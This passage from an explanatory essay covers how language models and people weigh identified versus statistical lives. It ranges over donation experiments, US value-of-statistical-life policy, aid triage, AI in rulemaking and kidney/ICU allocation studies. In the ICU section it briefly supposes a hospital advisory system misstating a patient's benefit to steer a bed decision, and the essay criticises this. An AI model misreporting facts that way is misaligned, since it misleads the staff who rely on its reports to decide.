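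Each prompt contained only one appeal, so to be consistent, a model would have had to imagine what it would give to the other victims and adjust its answer to match. The cost-effectiveness instruction was easier to follow because it named specific questions to consider about that appeal. Similarly, earlier research cited in *Relative Value Encoding in Large Language Models* found that telling models to estimate expected payoffs before they chose nearly eliminated their bias towards relative value. But Raiyan's cost-effectiveness prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning, and the criticism did not, so it is unclear which difference mattered.

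### Recognising the effect and acting on it

Raiyan reports that models correctly identified and defined the identifiable-victim effect 94.5% of the time, but this was easy because they were given the effect's name and asked whether they had heard of it. A model that can define a bias may still fail to detect it in ordinary text, or may detect it and still be influenced by it when making a decision.

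*BAIT* tested whether models can notice when a news article relies on an identifiable victim. Trained annotators marked passages in 50 articles that could trigger any of nine biases, and six models from 2026, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6, tried to find the same passages. Scores range from 0 to 1 and are lower when a model misses passages or marks the wrong ones. Even with ten annotated articles as examples, the models averaged only 0.09 at locating passages that relied on an identifiable victim, one of the lowest scores for any bias. They scored higher, about 0.4, at telling whether an article contained such a passage at all.

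The two human annotators often disagreed too, but much less than this. Only seven articles contained the effect, so the score is imprecise. For three other biases, models often marked text with an obvious surface feature, such as a quoted expert, even when the text did not meet the definition. They may also mistake any named person in a news story for an identifiable victim, but *BAIT* did not check this.

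A separate experiment shows that emotional details can change models' choices whether or not the models identify those details as a source of bias. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) gave 22 models dilemmas in which someone could break a moral rule to help others. They then added vivid suffering, such as "terrified screams", replaced strangers with the decision-maker's family, or spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, while trying to keep the number of people and the main outcomes the same.

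Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule, usually by 5 to 15 percentage points. On average, spelling out the benefits had the largest effect, followed by vivid suffering and then family ties. In a survey of 132 people using 20 of the dilemmas, the order was different:

| Added detail | Increase in people's willingness to break the rule |
|---|---|
| Family or other close relationship | 12.2 points |
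| Vivid suffering | 10.5 points |
| Explicit benefits | 8.3 points |

This is a better test of vividness than the Rokia appeals, because the two versions of each dilemma differed in far fewer ways. But it shows only that emotional detail can influence models, because they did not have to choose between one identified person and several statistical ones. The results barely changed when Sauter and Schirmer turned on the models' built-in reasoning, which gives little support to the idea that reasoning generally builds up emotion.

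A model's answer to the plain dilemma did not predict how much the added details would change that answer. Models that strongly favoured following the rule shifted about as much as models with no clear preference. A developer therefore cannot assume that a model that answers plain cases sensibly will still do so when a case includes a distressing story.

Sauter and Schirmer also made a model more or less sensitive to context without changing the prompt. They identified a pattern in the model's internal activity associated with responding to contextual details, then strengthened or weakened it while the model was running, a technique called activation steering. This requires access to the model's internals, and they did not try it on donations. It might also weaken responses that a developer would want to keep, such as taking account of how badly someone is suffering.

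### Seeing both appeals at once

Showing a model both appeals removes the need to imagine the alternative. In Raiyan's fourth experiment, models that saw one appeal at a time gave the named child $2.94 and the statistical victims $2.78, a gap of 16 cents (*d* = 0.14). Other prompts told the model about both and let it divide $5 between Rokia, a general fund for millions of people in the food crisis, and itself. On average, it gave Rokia $2.47 and the fund $1.28, and kept $1.31. (The paper attributes the extra six cents to rounding.)

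When models saw both appeals and could choose between them, Rokia, the named child, received nearly two-thirds of the money donated, and the gap between the two kinds of victim rose to $1.19. Raiyan concludes that joint evaluation halves the preference, from 0.14 to 0.07, but the 0.07 compares gifts to the named child alone with the average of $2.85 from models that saw both appeals, not what each kind of victim received from those models.

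A gap within one budget is not directly comparable with a gap between separate gifts, because money given to Rokia is no longer available to the fund. Even so, this result does not look like a reduction in the preference. It also differs from Kogut and Ritov's finding that people stopped favouring a single child over a group once they saw both together. The models still favoured the single child, and they donated more in total than when they saw only one appeal.

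The allocation prompt was biased. It always listed Rokia first and described the first option as helping her "specifically", while the fund addressed a "broader food crisis". It did not state how many people either gift would help. A fairer test would vary the order and include estimates of each option's expected benefit, like those the mining authority has for the drill and the equipment. If a model still gave most of the money to the named child after reading that the fund would save three times as many lives, that would be much stronger evidence of a preference for identified victims than any of these donations.

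## Advice on public policy and risk

In the donation experiments, a model had $5 of imaginary money to give away. Officials who write safety rules deal with far larger sums, and with deaths whose victims nobody can identify in advance. In the United States, they usually put a dollar value on those deaths, which makes it unusually easy to see how much weight they give to a statistical life.

### How American agencies use the number

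Since 1981, presidents of both parties have required federal agencies to compare the costs and benefits of major rules. Analysts estimate how many deaths a rule would prevent, multiply by the value of a statistical life, add any other benefits and compare the total with the cost. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) puts the value at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. At the 2025 value, preventing five deaths with a guardrail programme would count as a benefit of $71 million.

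The EPA's usual figure is somewhat lower, roughly $11.7 million according to The Daily Beast, or about $7.4 million in 2006 dollars. In January 2026 the agency stopped applying it to two major air pollutants, fine particles and ozone. Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026) reported that the change first appeared in the analysis of a rule on power plants, where the agency called its past estimates too uncertain. ABC News (2026) reported that the EPA's administrator, Lee Zeldin, replied that the agency would still consider lives saved, but it no longer gives those lives a dollar value, while it still counts the costs to industry in dollars.

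Uncertainty is a weak reason for leaving the deaths out, because an analyst who cannot say exactly how many people a rule will save can often still say whether it will save enough to justify its cost. Robinson reports the EPA's figures for its recent standard on fine particles in *Ignoring lifesaving when regulating air pollution*. The agency expected the standard to cost about $590 million in 2032 and prevent at least 2,000 deaths that year, or less than $300,000 per death prevented. If each prevented death is valued at $11.7 million, preventing 51 would justify the cost. The power plant rule will cost industry about $22.6 million a year, according to Health Policy Watch, so at the same value it would need to prevent only two deaths a year.

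Robinson warns that omitting the benefits "promotes a false sense that they are zero". The economist Kip Viscusi, who helped develop the government's method, told Newsday that a zero value for expected lives saved was "unprecedented". Outside researchers still estimate the benefits. In November 2026, Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* estimated that air pollution from the repeal of standards for cars and power plants would add about $780 billion to the benefits already forgone. A language model that summarised only the EPA's analysis would omit such estimates, even if it weighed identified and statistical lives equally.

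PolicyRisk's *CPSC returns to single VSL for all ages* describes how another agency, the Consumer Product Safety Commission, dropped an extra weight for children. The commission's 2024 guidance had set the value of a statistical life (VSL) for people under 18 at twice the adult figure, up to about $26 million. It withdrew that guidance and has used one value for all ages since February 2026. The benefit of a cot rule that would save ten babies is now valued at half what it was under the 2024 guidance.

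### Do statistical people have weaker rights?

The American legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling objected to using cost-benefit analysis for decisions about risks to life in her 2000 article *The Rights of Statistical People*. The law does not let anyone kill a known person because the killer would gain more than the victim's life is worth. She argued that cost-benefit analysis allows something very similar when the victims are unknown.

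Suppose that a factory's fumes will kill one person and that controlling them would cost $50 million. If everyone knew the victim would be the woman next door, the owner could not use that cost as a defense. But if the victim could be any of the city's million residents, a regulator may compare the cost with the $14.2 million value of a statistical life and let the owner keep polluting. In Heinzerling's view, the second victim has lost a right only because nobody can name her in advance, and the phrase "statistical life" hides that loss by describing a death as a collection of small risks.

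Her argument supports equal treatment by raising the protection of statistical people to the level that identified people already have. It mainly concerns harm that one party does to another. It has less force when a mining authority divides a fixed sum between a drill and safety equipment, because some miners will go without help however it divides the money.

Economists reply that the number is a price for small risks, not for a person. People accept such risks whenever they drive to a cheaper shop, and a right never to bear them would rule out ambulances as well as factories. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks every risk is a violation, but it does less to show that the people in the city have agreed to anything. Each of them bears a one-in-a-million risk, worth $14.20 at the official rate, but under the usual test the owner keeps his $50 million and pays them nothing.

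The economists' other reply is that officials who refuse to name a number still make the trade-off, only less openly. The EPA's change gives this some support, since it removed the deaths from the dollar comparison but left the costs in. Heinzerling could answer that protection should never have depended on the comparison. American law is sometimes consistent with her view. In 2001 the Supreme Court held that the EPA must set national air quality standards without considering cost. But many other rules require officials to weigh costs, and under those rules a value of $11.7 million per life protects statistical people much better than no value at all.

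### What favouring identified people would do to a budget

An adviser could give identified people extra weight without saying so, by recommending a different list of projects. Suppose a national safety agency has $80 million, and each option it could fund costs $10 million. Eight options are prevention projects that would save 5, 4, 3, 2.5, 2, 1.5, 1.2 and 1 lives on average, respectively. The other eight are emergencies, and funding one would raise a trapped person's chance of survival from zero to 90%. The adviser multiplies each identified life by some weight and then picks the eight best options.

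| Weight on an identified life | Prevention projects funded | Rescues funded | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 20.2 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 19.2 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 16.5 |
| 5 | 1 | 7 | 11.3 |
| No limit | 0 | 8 | 7.2 |

If the agency doubles the weight it gives to identified lives, it saves only one fewer person, because the first rescues replace the least effective projects. The losses grow quickly at higher weights. With no limit on the weight, which is the rule of rescue in its pure form, the agency saves about a third as many people as it could have.

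Raiyan found that, on average, models donated about 7% more to named children than to statistical victims. If models gave identified lives the same weight of 1.07 in policy advice, the preference would be harmless here because they would not fund any of the rescues. But when models divided $5 between Rokia and a general fund, they gave her nearly twice as much, and with a weight of that size they would fund three rescues. Nobody knows whether either ratio predicts advice about budgets.

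An official can infer from a recommendation how much weight the adviser gives an identified person. If it prefers a rescue expected to save 0.9 lives to a project expected to save 2.5, it must be giving the trapped person at least about 2.8 times the weight of a statistical life, or relying on some other reason that it ought to state.

### What a count of expected deaths leaves out

An adviser with a weight of exactly 1 can still give bad advice. Suppose 200 people live beside a chemical plant whose emissions give each of them a 1-in-100 lifetime risk of fatal cancer. Cleaning up the plant would prevent two deaths on average. For the same money, a new fuel standard would reduce the risk of death by one in a million for each of 3 million people, preventing three deaths on average. At $14.2 million per life, the fuel standard is worth $42.6 million and the clean-up $28.4 million.

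The 200 neighbours could reasonably object that their risk is 10,000 times as large as the one the standard would remove from anybody else. Adjusting the dollar value for the size of the risk hardly helps them. In the simplified version of Hammitt and Treich's model, concentrating the risk raises the value of the clean-up by only about 1%, because the compensation people need rises steeply only when death is nearly certain, whereas they can have a serious complaint about much smaller risks.

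Some regulators deal with this by limiting the risk to any one person. In a 1989 rule on benzene, the EPA treated a lifetime cancer risk of about 1 in 10,000 for the most exposed person as the normal upper limit of what was acceptable. Britain's Health and Safety Executive uses about 1 in 1,000 a year as the limit for workers. The plant's neighbours face 100 times the benzene limit, so an agency with such a rule would clean up the plant first and then spend the rest of its budget where it saved the most lives. In this example, the agency would save one fewer life in expectation than if it had spent the whole budget where it saved the most lives.

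The limit protects the neighbours because of the risk they face, although nobody can say which of them would have died. But it can't apply to every danger without forcing an authority to drill for every trapped miner, whose risk is above any limit. One way to avoid this is to apply the limit only to dangers that a company or an authority creates. However, a mine owner who left out an escape ladder would have helped to create the emergency, so the limit could still apply.

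An adviser needs to know the risk to each exposed person to apply a limit on that risk. The plant's risk looks negligible when averaged over 3 million people, at less than one in a million. In *EPA's cancer-risk data has gone dark*, Mulkey (2026) reported in August that the EPA's latest release of air pollution data left out its cancer-risk analysis. Someone who asks a model to compare two rules should therefore give it the expected deaths, the number of people exposed and the risk to each person.

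### Water, life stories and exchange rates

Nobody appears to have tested models on choices like these. The closest study of models as policy advisers, *Validity Without Ground Truth* (Alexander and Kling, 2026), concerns clean water. It borrows its method from economists who ask people what they would pay for things that no market sells. Such replies can't be checked against a correct answer, so the economists use scope tests and similar checks to see whether the replies change when they should.

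Alexander and Kling told six models to advise a four-person household on whether to vote for cleaner rivers and lakes if it meant paying an annual tax. They varied the improvement, the region, the household's income and the tax, which ran from $20 to $3,000, and collected 16,200 votes. Claude Haiku 4.5 recommended voting yes in all 600 of its first-round answers, even when the tax was $3,000 a year and the household's income was $75,000. GPT-4o mini was nearly as insensitive to cost. The two newest models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, almost never recommended a yes vote at $3,000, and they passed every scope test that Alexander and Kling could score.

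The harder scope test compared the household's own watershed with a surrounding region about 25 times larger. The table shows estimated annual values of a one-level improvement in water quality for a household with an income of $75,000. The averages for people come from an earlier survey and are only roughly comparable.

| | Another watershed | Own watershed | Whole region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $462 | $1,155 | $1,463 |
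| GPT-5.6 Terra | $925 | $1,623 | $2,066 |
| GPT-4o | $936 | $3,156 | $2,524 |
| People | $165 | $316 | $300 |

GPT-4o valued clean water in the whole region less than in one part of it, which is a mistake for an adviser however much clean water is worth. People's average was also slightly lower for the region than for their own watershed, though the difference could be due to chance. A model that copied people closely would therefore risk failing this test, so a model must differ from people to pass it clearly.

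The newest models also gave higher values than people did. Across the scenarios, Sonnet 5's values averaged about four times the human means and Terra's about six times. This gap does not prove the models wrong, since the survey answers are not necessarily right either, but it does show that an adviser can be consistent and still recommend far more spending than the public says it wants. If the same multiples applied to mortality risk, which nobody has tested, $14.2 million would become $57 million to $85 million. An official who wants the legal figure used should put it in the prompt.

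Income raises a similar problem. The two models' values rose two- to fivefold as household income went from $35,000 to $75,000, a much steeper rise than surveys of people usually find. American agencies generally use one value of a statistical life for rich and poor. A model left to set its own values might value a poor district's safety at a fraction of a rich one's and still pass the income test, which checks only that values do not fall as income rises.

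Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and about 2,900 Americans pairs of short life stories and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. The stories varied in income, age at death, hardship at work and other details. GPT-5.4's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did, and the researchers estimate that the model identified the majority's preference in 86% to 92% of pairs. They collected the model's answers before publishing the human results, so it could not have copied them.

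Economists have trouble measuring how much income people would give up for a longer life, a quantity closely related to the value of a statistical life. The usual source, studies of pay in dangerous jobs, depends on unusual workers and on how well people understand tiny risks. GPT-5.4's valuation of longevity was within 50% of the human estimate, which is impressive for a model but still imprecise for setting policy. An error of 50% either way would put the official figure anywhere from $7.1 million to $21.3 million, and whether a rule that cost $10 million per life saved passed a cost-benefit test would depend on where in that range the figure fell.

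In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues asked models which of two outcomes they preferred, such as saving 600 Christians or 500 Muslims from terminal illness. They fitted a scale of value to the answers to infer how the models trade off different people's lives. By this method, GPT-4o valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American ones.

A critic who reran the experiment suspected that the model was comparing two pieces of good news instead of choosing whom to save. With the original wording, his results implied that the model valued one Japanese life as much as 6.2 American lives. When he rewrote each option to state that the other group would die, that ratio fell to 1.7, and the ratio between atheists and Christians fell from 5.9 to 1.4. Mazeika's team replied that they had meant to ask about news relative to an assumed background, and that letting models reason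 first also brought the ratios much closer to equality. Their reply supports the experiment as a measure of something, but calling it "the value of a life" is misleading. An official choosing between two programmes needs an answer to the critic's version of the question, in which the group not chosen dies.

None of these experiments tests the effect of identification, because none varies it. Alexander and Kling's scenarios involve water quality and no deaths. Every life story in Abdel Haq and colleagues' study has a named protagonist, so a preference for named people would affect both options equally. Mazeika and colleagues compared groups of unnamed people who would all die without help, and varied their nationality or religion. A direct test would give a model two budget memos that differ only in whether anyone already knows who needs help, with the same costs, number of people and risk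 per person. A second pair could keep expected deaths the same and vary how evenly the risk is spread.

Telling a model which weights to use may not make it use them. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) worked out the weights implied by four models' decisions in simplified diagnosis tasks. All four models had trouble describing those weights accurately or adopting different ones on request. An agency that instructs its adviser to count every life equally should therefore check the recommendations against that instruction rather than rely on the model's account of what it did.

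### Who gets aid first

Humanitarian agencies have to choose between lives more often than most regulators do, and with less money each year. Nowak (2026), in *AllotNet*, cites preliminary figures showing that official development aid fell by 23.1% in real terms in 2025. The United Nations counts 239 million people in need in 2026, but its most tightly prioritised plan would reach only 87 million.

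AllotNet is a small model designed to learn from people's choices how much weight they give to seven ethical criteria when they allocate aid, and then to rank households. Nowak trained it on 5.6 million synthetic sessions of answers generated with known weights, then checked whether it could recover those weights. It passed all 16 checks, including recovering the exact order of the criteria. This is a sensible way to test the method, but the results don't show what real people think, since nobody has yet trained AllotNet on real answers. Nowak is also withholding the names of the criteria until 2030 to avoid influencing participants, so outsiders cannot tell whether identification or concentrated risk is among them.

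The system may build a queue for a human to review but may not reject anyone. This helps guard against a wrong score, but a household at number 200 million in a queue for 87 million places has in effect been rejected. The queue also contains only registered households. Nowak reports that a programme in Togo that used phone data to find the poorest people missed 53% of those it was meant to reach in the countryside. A vaccination campaign cannot be placed in a queue of households, because nobody knows which children it would save. An agency that let such a system manage its whole budget would therefore favour identified people, even if the seven weights were fair.

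### Models in American rulemaking

The department that publishes the $14.2 million figure also plans to have a language model draft its rules. In January 2026, ProPublica reported that transportation officials had shown staff how Google's Gemini could produce a proposed rule in minutes, and that the department had already used AI to draft an unpublished aviation rule. According to meeting notes, its general counsel said, "We want good enough." Mike Horton, its former acting AI chief, compared the plan to having a high school intern write the rules.

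Other agencies use models for narrower tasks. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (Ascher, 2026) describes a Treasury tool that can identify rules to repeal and draft the documents. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a model to analyse public comments, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*. None of these reports describes a model deciding what a life is worth, though it would be hard for the public to know if one had. Agencies must publish inventories of their AI uses, but in *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking*, Ascher had to ask one agency whether it had used AI in a particular rule and, if so, with what prompts and results.

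American law requires agencies to give reasons for their rules and consider alternatives. Jones and Ünel, in *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?*, think an agency is on safer legal ground if a model offers three possible standards with the advantages of each than if it offers only one, which the agency adopts. The same format would help with the choice between rescue and prevention. A model could describe the option that saves the most expected lives, the option that first helps those at greatest risk, and what would be lost by choosing each. Whoever has the authority to decide would then weigh them. Ascher also advises asking a model the same question more than once and in different words, which would expose a bias towards inaction or towards saying "no".

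A preference for identified people could probably affect a rule most easily through public comments. A mother whose son died in a faulty cot can write to the agency, and so can the owner of a factory that the rule would close. The children the rule would save cannot write, and their parents do not know that their children are the ones it would save. A model that condenses 10,000 comments into five pages has to divide the space among the mother, the factory owner and a table of injury statistics. Ascher suggests testing such summaries against the agency's own analysis of past comments. The agency could also give the model the same argument twice, once with a named victim and once without, and check whether both versions appear in the summary.

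## Advice in medicine

Doctors treat patients one at a time but follow guidelines that cover thousands. In 1990 the Canadian physician Donald Redelmeier and the psychologist Amos Tversky tested whether people judge the same medical case differently when they consider a single patient than when they consider a group.

The idea came from a bet devised by the economist Paul Samuelson. According to Nautilus' *Bias in the ER* (2017), Tversky told Redelmeier that most people refuse a single 50:50 bet to win $150 or lose $100, but accept 100 such bets in a row. Each bet is worth $25 on average, and someone who takes all 100 has less than a 2% chance of losing money overall. When Tversky asked for a medical equivalent, Redelmeier thought of doctors, who make much the same bet each time they see a patient with the same illness.

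Some participants in their study considered one patient, and others considered a group of patients just like that one. Doctors who considered one patient were more likely to order an additional test and less likely to ask about organ donation. In another scenario, students considered a blood condition whose treatment was risky but would do more good than harm on average. They recommended the treatment more often for one woman than for many, with an effect size (*d*) of about 0.4.

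Many doctors wrote to the journal to object. Redelmeier and Tversky replied that the conflict was within the doctor's own mind as well as between the patient and society. They thought it "odd to endorse a treatment for every case and reject it in general". Suppose a $50 test finds a treatable disease in one of every 10,000 tired patients. A doctor who orders it for each of 10,000 patients spends $500,000 to find one case. If she would reject a screening programme with the same cost and result, at least one of her judgements needs revising.

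Later studies have mostly failed to find the difference. In *Further Explorations of Medical Decisions for Individuals and for Groups*, Dekay, Nickerson and colleagues (2000) gave the blood-condition scenario to 1,013 prospective jurors. They varied whether it concerned one patient or a group, whether it gave the risks as probabilities or as percentages of people, and the wording of the possible answers. None of this significantly changed how strongly the jurors recommended treatment. In the conditions closest to the original, *d* was only about 0.1. When the researchers reduced the answers to yes or no, jurors who saw the revised wording recommended treatment more often for the group, the opposite of the original result.

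The jurors answered only the question that had gone to students, so we can infer little from their answers about doctors' extra tests or their reluctance to discuss organ donation. A 1994 study by Hux, Levinton and Naylor, which is closer to medical practice, found no sign that doctors' willingness to prescribe a drug to one patient differed from their willingness to recommend it in a guideline. Doctors may also be reluctant to discuss organ donation simply because asking a sick person about their death is much harder than writing a policy for someone else to carry out.

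Samuelson's pattern may not apply to groups of patients because a gambler who wins $150 and loses $100 is $50 better off, whereas one patient's extra years do not compensate another patient for years lost. In a 1992 study, Redelmeier and Tversky found that doctors and students were more willing to recommend a risky treatment for knee pain when the same patient would have it repeatedly. People seem more willing to add up gains and losses within one life than across several, a distinction contractualists also make.

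### What a doctor owes the patient in the room

Redelmeier described a doctor as "the perfect agent for the patient as well as the protector of society", and the two roles can conflict. A course of antibiotics may be the safest choice for the patient, but overprescribing breeds resistant bacteria that will harm people nobody can yet identify.

Someone who values all lives equally can still support a rule that tells doctors to put their own patients first, within limits that doctors don't set themselves. Patients describe embarrassing symptoms and agree to unpleasant treatment partly because they trust the doctor to act for them. If doctors openly weighed each patient against strangers, some patients would hide things or stay away, and future patients would suffer too.

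This loyalty comes from the relationship between doctor and patient, and has little to do with whether the patient is identified. A family doctor may have 2,000 registered patients. If a programme of blood pressure checks would prevent one stroke a year among them, the person it saves is a statistical life but is still her patient. Loyalty gives her no general reason to cancel the checks to spend longer with whoever is in the waiting room. She also does not owe this loyalty to a patient in another town whose name and photograph she has seen in the newspaper.

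A hospital is responsible for everyone who may need it, and a national health service for the whole population, which is part of why NICE rejected the rule of rescue. Hospitals and health services should usually leave advocacy for individual patients to doctors and decide themselves how to divide beds and money.

### The last intensive-care bed

Suppose a hospital has one intensive-care bed left at six in the evening. Ruth has just arrived with severe pneumonia. She has a 70% chance of surviving on an ordinary ward and a 90% chance in intensive care, but only if she goes there now. Based on the hospital's records, there is a 90% chance that one more patient, sicker than Ruth, will arrive that night. That patient would have a 30% chance of surviving without the bed and an 80% chance with it.

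Giving Ruth the bed saves 0.2 lives on average. Holding it saves

0.9 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 0.45.

Over 100 such nights, giving the bed to the patient at the door would save about 20 people, and holding it would save about 45. The hospital should hold the bed whenever the chance of the later arrival is above 40%, because at 40% both choices would save the same number of people on average (0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2).

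| Whom the system advises | What it should recommend | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth's doctor | Ask for the bed, and describe Ruth's chances accurately | 0.20 if the hospital agrees |
| The hospital's bed manager | Hold the bed for tonight's arrival | 0.45 |
| A regional service with a free bed 40 minutes away | Move Ruth there and hold this bed | 0.62 |

The last figure assumes the journey would lower Ruth's chance of survival by three percentage points, so she gains 0.17 instead of 0.2. The regional adviser does better because it can use more beds. If the hospital refuses Ruth the bed, her doctor should ask for the transfer too. If there is no other bed, the doctor's adviser and the hospital's adviser will give conflicting advice, and neither will have made a mistake.

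Their disagreement is useful only if each reports the facts accurately. Suppose the doctor's system, to be fair to a patient who might arrive later tonight, reports that intensive care would raise Ruth's chance of survival by 10 points instead of 20. The bed manager already takes the later patient into account, so he or she will hold the bed for that patient whenever the chance of an arrival is above 20%, including on nights when Ruth should have had it. If the system exaggerates her benefit to 40 points, she will get the bed unless the chance of an arrival is above 80%. A system that serves both the doctor and the hospital should therefore say each time which of them it is advising.

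The hospital's adviser can favour Ruth without giving her life extra weight. If the later patient would also gain only 20 points from the bed, holding it would save 0.18 lives on average, slightly fewer than giving it to Ruth. When two patients would benefit about equally, the one already there should usually get the bed because the other may never come. The hospital also needs to check its forecast regularly, since overestimating arrivals will leave people like Ruth on the ward while a bed stays empty.

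An ex ante contractualist would reach a different answer, because on that view Ruth has by far the strongest claim. Her chance of being saved by the bed is 0.2, whereas in a town of 300,000 people, each resident's chance of being tonight's patient and being saved by the bed is on average less than two in a million. But like the miners voting before a collapse, residents who were as likely to be in Ruth's position as in the later patient's would choose a rule of holding the bed. Doctors who support that rule and then make an exception for every patient like Ruth would be doing what Redelmeier and Tversky called odd.

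### How models choose between two patients

The main evidence on models in medicine concerns blame. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) tested 12 models, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of 19 configurations. The models read about two patients who needed the same kidney. Patient A had no harmful habits, while Patient B had drunk heavily, used drugs, smoked or eaten badly. The scenarios came from an earlier study of people, so the models' answers could be compared with human answers.

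Models and people rated Patient B's responsibility for the harmful habit almost identically, averaging 4.43 and 4.42 respectively on a scale from 1 to 5. In a second set of scenarios, Patient B had given up the habit, and participants also had to decide who should get the kidney.

| | People | Models with reasoning | Models without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the kidney to Patient A | 67.6% | 9.4% | 24.7% |

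Most of the models chose at random in nearly every trial. They also rated deciding by Patient B's habits as more unfair than people did (5.6 against 3.9 on a seven-point scale). But Llama 4 Scout gave the kidney to Patient A almost every time. GPT-5.4 mini's choices were closest to people's overall, but it gave the kidney to Patient B about 20% of the time, compared with 3.2% for people.

The prompts told models to act as participants in a study, which raises the question, as in the donation experiments, of whether the models were only predicting what people would do. That seems unlikely here, because a model that predicted people's choices well would usually have picked Patient A.

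Hosseini and colleagues interpret the random choices as a stable commitment to fair procedure. When models rated Patient B highly responsible but still chose at random, they usually acknowledged the responsibility in their written reasoning and set it aside for fairness. The researchers accept that training on human ratings may encourage random choices, but doubt that it fully explains them, because the models call non-random choices unfair and reasoning does not weaken the pattern. Neither observation rules out training as the full explanation, though. Training could teach a model to call non-random choices unfair as easily as to avoid them.

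The models were also more lenient than people towards patients who could not have known the risk. Models without reasoning gave Patient A the kidney 37.4% of the time when Patient B had known that the habit could cause kidney failure, but only 12.6% of the time when Patient B had no easy way to find out. People's judgements hardly changed. When a person or an AI had wrongly told Patient B that the habit was safe, the models chose much as they did when Patient B had no information, and the source of the advice made little difference.

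Choosing at random did not reduce the expected benefit in these scenarios, because the patients were otherwise identical and the habit did not affect how well the transplant would work. It would be a poor rule for the intensive-care bed, where drawing lots between Ruth and tonight's arrival would save 0.325 lives on average, compared with 0.45 for holding the bed. Hosseini and colleagues' hip replacement scenario was closer to the intensive-care case, because smoking made recovery harder. Claude Haiku without reasoning gave the non-smoker the operation 85% of the time, although it had always chosen at random for kidneys and lung cancer treatment. Across all the models, however, the shift was small enough to be due to chance.

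### Other kidney studies

An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026), found almost the opposite. Models rarely chose to flip a coin between two patients, even when they had that option, whereas people chose it fairly often. In the later study, Hosseini and colleagues tried several wordings for random choice, including "flip a coin", and their models still preferred it. They attribute the difference to the patients, who in the earlier study differed in age, drinking or number of dependants, so a model could find a reason to prefer one. The later study also used mostly newer models, which may have contributed.

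The earlier models often weighed facts about patients differently from people. When patients varied in age, drinking and general health, people usually put the most weight on age, but many models put more weight on drinking. The two DeepSeek models chose the younger patient whatever the other facts were. In cases that divided people, models gave more weight than people did to the years of life a transplant would add, and less to how long a patient had waited. Each model's answers also varied much less than answers from different people. Across 14 choices, 17% of people's answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6% of each model's answers.

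Dickerson and colleagues then trained four smaller models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people. The best, Qwen 3 14B, went from predicting 58% of people's later choices to 77%. The trained models also began to choose the coin flip, but in more than 60% of those cases the person had made a definite choice. A hospital could probably use this method to bring a model closer to its patients' views, but the model would still be poor at recognising which cases people find hard.

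It is also unclear how stable people's views are. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 Americans about who should get a kidney. Four changed their minds during the interview, and six were unsure of their judgements, with some saying that more information about the patients might change their answers. A model that matched the majority's first answers might therefore be copying views that some of those people would soon revise. Seventeen of the 20 wanted AI to be used cautiously, with substantial human oversight.

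Murray, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical AI on the Waitlist*, used records of real donors and patients from the American transplant system. They gave three models, since superseded, 20 kidneys with 15 candidates each, and asked them either to choose one candidate or to rank them all. The form of the question affected which candidates the models favored. When the prompt left out blood type, height and weight, Gemini 2.0 Pro chose fewer Black candidates than it did with the full information when asked to pick one, but placed more of them near the top when asked to rank everyone.

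The models also made basic mistakes. In a separate test, Murray and colleagues asked the models whether a kidney and a patient were compatible in blood type, height and weight. Even when the prompt stated the rules, no model was right more than 88% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given the rules without examples, missed half of the compatible pairs. A model that makes these mistakes can give bad advice about scarce organs even if it values patients' lives fairly.

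### Testing advice about patients who have not arrived

These kidney studies show where models differ from people in judging blame, age or waiting time. Because every patient in them is an individual with a description or a record, they don't show how models weigh a patient who is already there against someone nobody can identify yet. The intensive-care case could test that directly. In each version below, Ruth needs the bed now, and there is a 90% chance that another patient will need it at nine o'clock and gain 50 points from it.

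| What the model reads about the other patient | Expected lives saved by holding the bed |
|---|---|
| Daniel Price is in an ambulance, and there is a 90% chance that he will need intensive care | 0.45 |
| An unnamed man is in an ambulance, with the same 90% chance | 0.45 |
| Nobody is ill yet, but records show a 90% chance that someone will arrive who needs intensive care | 0.45 |

Comparing the first two versions would show the effect of a name, and comparing the second and third would show whether the model gives more weight to a man already in danger than to a risk spread across the town. The experimenter could then vary the 90% chance to find the lowest at which the model would hold the bed. If it held the bed for Daniel at 40% but for the predicted patient only at 60%, it would be giving the predicted patient two-thirds of Daniel's weight.

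The same test could repeat Redelmeier and Tversky's comparison by asking for advice about tonight and, in a separate prompt, for a rule covering 100 such nights. The result of the donation experiments depended on a few texts, so this test should use many patients and wordings. Half of the prompts should begin with the bed already promised to Ruth and half with it reserved, to separate a preference for Ruth from a preference for leaving things as they are. Researchers should also ask the model to calculate the expected lives saved, so that they can tell an arithmetic mistake from a preference.

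Finally, each prompt should specify whether the model is advising Ruth's doctor or the hospital. A model may be giving good advice both times if it tells the doctor to request the bed for Ruth but tells the hospital to hold it. If the model favours Ruth even when advising the hospital, and favours her more strongly when the other patient is only predicted, it is probably giving identified patients extra weight.

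## Whether an AI adviser should correct the preference or defer to it

If tests like these showed that a model gives identified people extra weight, its developer could try to train that preference out, or leave it in because many users share it. A model without the preference would still have to respond to users who have it.

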